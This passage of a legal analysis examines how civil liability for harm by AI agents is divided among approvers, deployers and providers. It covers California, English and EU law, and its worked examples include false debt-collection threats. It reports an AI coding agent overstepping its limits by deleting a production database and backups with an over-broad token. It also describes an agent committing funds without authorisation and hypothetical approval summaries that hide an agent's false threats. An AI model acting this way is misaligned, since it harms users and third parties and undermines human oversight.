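A provider could contribute far more to a crime through an agent than through a chatbot, yet have far less reason to suspect it, so there may be less evidence that the provider knew. A user may have an agent help with a theft without ever mentioning theft, whereas asking a chatbot about a shooting involves mentioning the shooting.

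Checkpoints could reduce that difference. If a prompt shows whose password the agent is about to use and the user clicks "approve", the provider has a short record of the decision. Its staff could recognise a break-in from that record much more easily than from thousands of technical steps.

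## Dividing civil liability between user, deployer and provider

A provider that knew too little to be an accomplice may still have been careless, and carelessness is usually enough for a civil claim. A court can also divide damages between companies, which it can't do with guilt. If a theft costs a competitor $1 million, three companies can pay $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000 to cover the full loss.

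Courts use percentages of fault for two purposes. If the victim was partly at fault, the court reduces the damages by the victim's share. If several defendants are liable, one that has paid more than its share can recover the excess from the others (contribution). Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any one defendant, so a provider with 10% of the fault may have to pay all the damages and then seek the excess from the others. California keeps this rule for financial losses, but each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and distress.

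A judge or jury sets each party's percentage of liability by weighing how careless that party was and how much the carelessness contributed to the harm. Counting actions is a poor way to divide damages, just as it is a poor way to decide guilt. Under that method, someone who gave five approvals while an agent took 2,000 actions would bear 0.25% of the loss, whether the approval prompts described a fraud in detail or hid it completely.

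### California

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. This covers providers and deployers, and probably also people who approve an agent's steps, since someone who decides an agent's next step is using it.

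Air Canada tried a version of this excuse when it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2022, the chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill behind section 1714.46, recounts the case and reports finding no defendant who had won with such an argument.

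The section does not make anyone automatically liable, and claimants still have to prove every part of their case. Two business groups had worried that the bill would prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI. But the section as enacted lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault.

A company can't argue that its agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and much of the evidence for the two arguments would be the same. The result may depend on how precisely a court describes the harm. Hardly anyone could predict that an agent would invent a court order against a particular debtor, but anyone who uses such agents can predict that one will sometimes write something false. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that the more general description helps to show that somebody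 owed a duty of care, but argues that it does not settle how to divide the fault.

### England and Wales

English courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) sets out how the existing law would probably apply. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published this legal statement in July 2026. It does not bind the courts, and it covers only unintended harm.

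Companies with a contract between them generally divide a loss as the contract provides, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Without a contract, most claims depend on negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused foreseeable harm.

The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm caused by an AI's autonomous acts, unless such acts were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's further view that much depends on the supervision someone exercised "or should have" exercised. A company therefore can't improve its legal position by supervising an agent less than it should.

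Deliberate misuse is different because the criminal's own decision normally breaks the chain of causation. A knife manufacturer, for example, isn't normally liable for a stabbing. Anthropic would likewise be unlikely to owe damages to GTG-1002's victims unless it could and should have prevented the misuse.

An agent may also have two providers with different liability risks. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a company selling a narrow application, such as a debt-collection agent, is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The supplier of the underlying general-purpose model is usually not liable for uses that were unforeseeable or that others had not tested enough.

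Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI, because it is not a legal person, but an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses one carelessly. If a clerk carelessly approves a harmful step, the victim can therefore claim against the employer because of the clerk's fault. If the clerk was careful but the summary they were shown was misleading, the victim has to show that the employer itself was careless, for example in how it chose or set up the agent. The main exception is for duties that a company cannot delegate. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the example of a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, which can make the hospital liable for an AI's mistake even if it was reasonable to use the AI.

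Reviewing an AI's work can increase liability. A person who checks a defamatory statement before publication is more likely to count as its publisher. A business that deploys an AI to publish statements to the public will probably count as a publisher even if no one reviews them, which weakens the incentive to remove reviewers. For false statements that cause financial loss, Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that the Taskforce would look for carelessness in the design, testing and deployment of the chatbot. An approver who had no part in those decisions would be less exposed to liability.

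Some victims may get no compensation. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that people had asked about harm that occurs even though it was reasonable to deploy the AI. Britain's strict liability for manufacturers of defective products does not cover pure software, and the Law Commission is reviewing that rule. It can also be difficult to prove which of several mistakes caused a loss, although Lavy thinks this gap is more theoretical than real. When several careless acts combine to cause one harm, the courts can sometimes ask whether each made a "material contribution", even if none was enough by itself.

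### The European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further than British law by treating software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. A company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The manufacturer is strictly liable for harm from a defect, and its contracts can't take away the victim's claim. Under Article 13, somebody else's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes, but the victim's own fault can. Carelessness by a deployer's clerk would therefore not reduce an injured person's claim against the provider.

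But the directive covers only some victims and losses. According to a European Parliament summary, it compensates only individuals, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. It excludes money lost through a bad payment and the loss of a company's business records. Most of the harm an office agent is likely to cause would be purely financial, so the directive would not cover it. ActuIA contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's warning in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses.

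The European Commission proposed separate rules on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act mainly gives regulators powers over AI companies and doesn't provide a general right to damages.

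Two articles of the EU AI Act could still help to define careful supervision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, resisting automation bias and stopping them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that gave a clerk two-line summaries and no authority to stop the agent would struggle to meet that standard.

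These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law delayed them and they are not yet in force. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The stand-alone category includes AI for hiring and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. An agent that only writes to customers or collects debts may fall outside it.

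National courts can assign liability without new legislation. In June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for AI-written search summaries that falsely connected two publishers with scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The court rejected Google's argument that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources. The same reasoning would make it harder for a deployer to blame people for believing its agent.

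### Who should have the duty of care?

Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that using an AI should not lower anyone's duty of care. A firm is liable if one of its human debt collectors lies to a debtor at work, so on this view a firm that replaces them with an agent should be liable for the same lie. This would close the gap in English law that appears when a careful clerk relies on a misleading summary. It also seems fair to victims, who have no say in whether a person or a machine contacts them. But it covers only what the deployer owes the victim, not how much of that the provider should repay.

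Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes holding developers strictly liable for harm from advanced AI systems. His reasoning is partly that courts in negligence cases tend to ask whether a company took the usual precautions, and nobody yet knows which precautions would make such systems safe. Under strict liability, victims would not have to reconstruct thousands of actions to discover who was careless. Weil would also require insurance and allow punitive damages for dangerous conduct that narrowly avoided a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for.

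However, a deployer has less reason to supervise an agent if the developer pays for its mistakes. A court could reduce this problem by letting the developer recover some of the money from a careless deployer, but it would then have to assess fault after all. Strict liability may be better suited to harms that only the developer could have prevented than to harms that depend on how a customer set up the agent. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for a narrower group, companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

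### Judging the approval prompt

Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard" judges the system that asks for approval as well as the person who gives it. It has four requirements:

- before a high-risk action, the agent must describe what it plans to do and get explicit approval;
- it must show its sources and how uncertain it is when people may rely on its advice;
- during long tasks, it must check that it is still pursuing the user's goal;
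- the company that controls the records must keep a log that nobody can secretly alter.

An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects outsiders, or has significant financial or legal consequences. The requirement to describe the action matters most for approvers. If an approval prompt shows a command without its effect, or a total without its source, the company has not met the standard, even though it asked.

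Yao applies this to Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares him to a client who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result. Under agency law, such a client, unlike an employer, is generally not liable for how the contractor achieves it. On this view, Heyneman had authorised the goal but not the sponsorship, and the companies that let the agent make financial commitments without asking may be liable.

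The comparison with human contractors is useful but incomplete, because a victim can sue a contractor who causes harm, while an AI agent has no money and can't be a defendant. Making the agent's developer pay is therefore a new rule, and it needs a better justification than the one used for contractors. Yao partly justifies it by the developer's power to limit what the agent can do. That argument is persuasive for a spending cap, but less so if the user gave the agent a credit card and told it to do whatever was necessary.

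Switching to an autonomous mode can count against the user under Yao's standard if the user understood the risk and the permission was specific. Permission to "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a provider whose agent invents accusations about a third person. If a company controlled the log but failed to keep proper records, a court could assume the missing records would have hurt the company's case, or require the company to prove it was not at fault.

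The standard is easier to audit than the quality of an agent's judgment, because a court can check whether a prompt appeared and what it contained. But Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested whether these features improve supervision, and that people may get used to the prompts. A provider could satisfy the first requirement with an accurate warning that most approvers click through, as most did in Anthropic's study.

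Mukherjee and Chang propose widening the evidence with an "operational agency graph", a map of how people, companies and AI systems influenced one another before a harm. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The map would connect the copying to the user's request, the deployer's settings and the developer's safeguards, so that a court could divide fault among the three parties. It would also help identify people who never appeared at a checkpoint. But two companies can influence the same action and differ greatly in how careless they were, so someone still has to judge each connection.

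Under Roman law, a master who ordered a slave to make a deal was liable for all of it, while a master who had only given the slave a fund to manage was liable up to the fund's value. A modern version might make deployers fully liable for the steps they approved and cap their liability for the rest. Businesses could then predict their liability, but victims would bear any loss above the cap, and companies would have a reason to approve as little as possible.

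### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent deleted the database and the backups of the same storage volume in nine seconds, with one request to Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

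The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate system for testing, but it used an access token with broad permissions, according to AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane*. The disruption lasted about 30 hours. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that PocketOS has since recovered its data.

If PocketOS sued in California, neither Cursor nor Anthropic could argue that the agent had acted autonomously, but each could still argue that others were at fault. Cursor might point to the broad token, PocketOS might point to Cursor's safeguards, and both might blame Railway for allowing one request to delete a database along with its backups. The new EU directive would not help, because PocketOS is a company and the data were for professional use.

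PocketOS's contracts would probably matter more than any of these arguments. With the data restored, most of the remaining loss is probably lost business and disruption costs. American and English courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the parties had a contract or a similarly close relationship. The car-rental businesses would have the same difficulty suing Cursor, so they would probably have to claim against PocketOS.

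Because the deletion was irreversible, the agent should have described it and waited for approval under Yao's standard. But a tired approver could have missed the warning. A token that worked only in the test environment, or a delay before Railway deleted anything permanently, would have protected the data even if nobody was paying attention. PocketOS's share of the fault should depend heavily on who created the token and whether a narrower one was available. Railway's share should depend heavily on whether it could easily have kept the backups separate.

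After the deletion, the agent wrote what Crane called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. An agent can't admit liability on behalf of Cursor or Anthropic. The list is more useful as evidence that somebody relied on written instructions, which an agent can disobey, to guard against a danger that called for a technical block.

### A million dollars of false threats

Suppose a debt-collection firm buys an agent from a provider and tells it to recover overdue payments. The agent takes 2,000 actions in five batches of 400, and an employee must approve each batch before it starts. Every batch includes 80 messages falsely claiming that a court has authorised the firm to take money from the recipient's wages. The 400 recipients pay an average of $2,500 that they do not owe, so the total loss is $1,000,000.

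US federal law forbids debt collectors from threatening legal action they cannot or do not intend to take, and the firm could well be liable to the recipients in every version below. The percentages apply to a negligence claim in which a court divides the loss among the three parties. They are illustrative, and a reasonable judge could differ from them by 10 or 20 points.

| What went wrong | Approver | Deployer | Provider |
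|---|---|---|---|
| The approver saw the threats and knew they were false | 50% ($500,000) | 40% ($400,000) | 10% ($100,000) |
| The summary hid the threats | 0% | 40% ($400,000) | 60% ($600,000) |
| The deployer had switched approvals off | 0% | 80% ($800,000) | 20% ($200,000) |
| The summary hid the threats, and the provider had ignored a known fault | 0% | 15% ($150,000) | 85% ($850,000) |

**The approver saw the threats.** The employee gets the largest share because they knew about the lie and could have stopped it with one click. The firm gets 40% because it used an agent for legally sensitive messages and had no second check on claims about court orders. If it had trained the employee to refuse such messages and regularly checked a sample, 20% might be fairer, with the employee taking the other 20%. The provider's share is small because its agent, though it wrote the lies, displayed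 them clearly and waited for an answer. The firm would probably have to pay the employee's share too under vicarious liability, bringing its total to $900,000.

The division changes if the summaries hid the threats from the employee until the third checkpoint. Each of the five batches caused $200,000 of the loss. For the first two together, the employee would owe nothing, the firm $160,000 and the provider $240,000. For the other three together, the employee would owe $300,000, the firm $240,000 and the provider $60,000. In total, the employee would owe $300,000, the firm $400,000 and the provider $300,000.

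If the prompt showed only "80 final reminders ready to send" and none of the threats, the employee had no reason to refuse. The provider bears 60% of the liability because it designed a prompt that left out the legally important part of the messages. The firm bears 40% because it could easily have discovered the problem. One action in five was a false threat, so someone who read ten randomly chosen actions from a batch would have had about an 89% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the firm had written the summary template itself, the split should be closer to 40% for the provider and 60% for the firm.

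**The deployer had switched approvals off.** The agent ran all five batches without asking anyone. The firm bears 80% of the liability because it removed the only human check and put nothing in its place. The provider bears 20% because it let a customer turn off approval for messages with legal consequences after giving only a general warning. The provider's share would be smaller if it had warned specifically about invented court orders, and much larger if it had made "off" the default.

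The firm might argue that approvals would not have prevented the harm. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's mistake. If an employee had only a 13.6% chance of noticing a problem, the rate Anthropic measured, the claimant could not show this by pointing to one missing prompt. But a false court order in plain English is easier to recognise than a dangerous computer command, and people in Yan's experiment blocked about 60% of an assistant's excessive actions. The firm's mistake was also broader than removing a prompt, because it had no other way to discover what its agent was telling people.

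**The provider had ignored a known fault.** In this version, other customers had already complained that the agent invented court orders, and the provider kept selling it without fixing it or issuing a warning. The provider's share of liability rises from 60% to 85% because only the provider knew about the danger. If it had warned the firm and the firm had kept using the agent, much of that increase should move to the firm.

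The firm's share falls from 40% to 15%, although it was just as careless as when the provider knew nothing. Shares of a million-dollar loss, unlike moral blame, have to add up to a fixed total, so one party's worse conduct reduces what another owes. If a court thought the provider's conduct was bad enough, it could instead add punitive damages, which would not reduce what the firm owed.

Under Ayres and Balkin's rule, the firm would have to compensate the recipients in full in all four versions, as if human employees had sent the messages. If Weil's rule covered a harm this ordinary, the provider would have to compensate them in full. Under either rule, the recipients would not have to argue about who designed the summary. The percentages would still matter when the party that paid asked the others to contribute.

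The EU's new directive would not cover the money the recipients lost. A recipient who developed a medically recognised psychological illness because of the threats could have a claim against the provider if the agent was defective.

### When one party cannot pay

Suppose the firm that switched approvals off owes $800,000 but has only $200,000. Under joint and several liability, the recipients can collect the remaining $800,000 of their loss from the provider, four times its share. If each company has to pay only its own share, the recipients get $400,000 in total and lose $600,000. The choice of rule doesn't change the companies' percentages, but it determines whether an innocent victim or a partly responsible company bears the risk that another company is bankrupt.

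Contracts can also change who finally pays. The provider's terms might require the firm to reimburse it for any claim about the agent's messages. If the summary hid the threats, the firm would then have to pay the provider's $600,000, even though it had not designed the summary. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, which often have less power and are not in the best position to identify risks.

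A small firm can rarely negotiate such a clause away, but the clause binds only the companies that agreed to it. The recipients could still sue the provider, which would then have to recover the money from the firm. If the firm had only $200,000, the provider would remain responsible for most of the loss.
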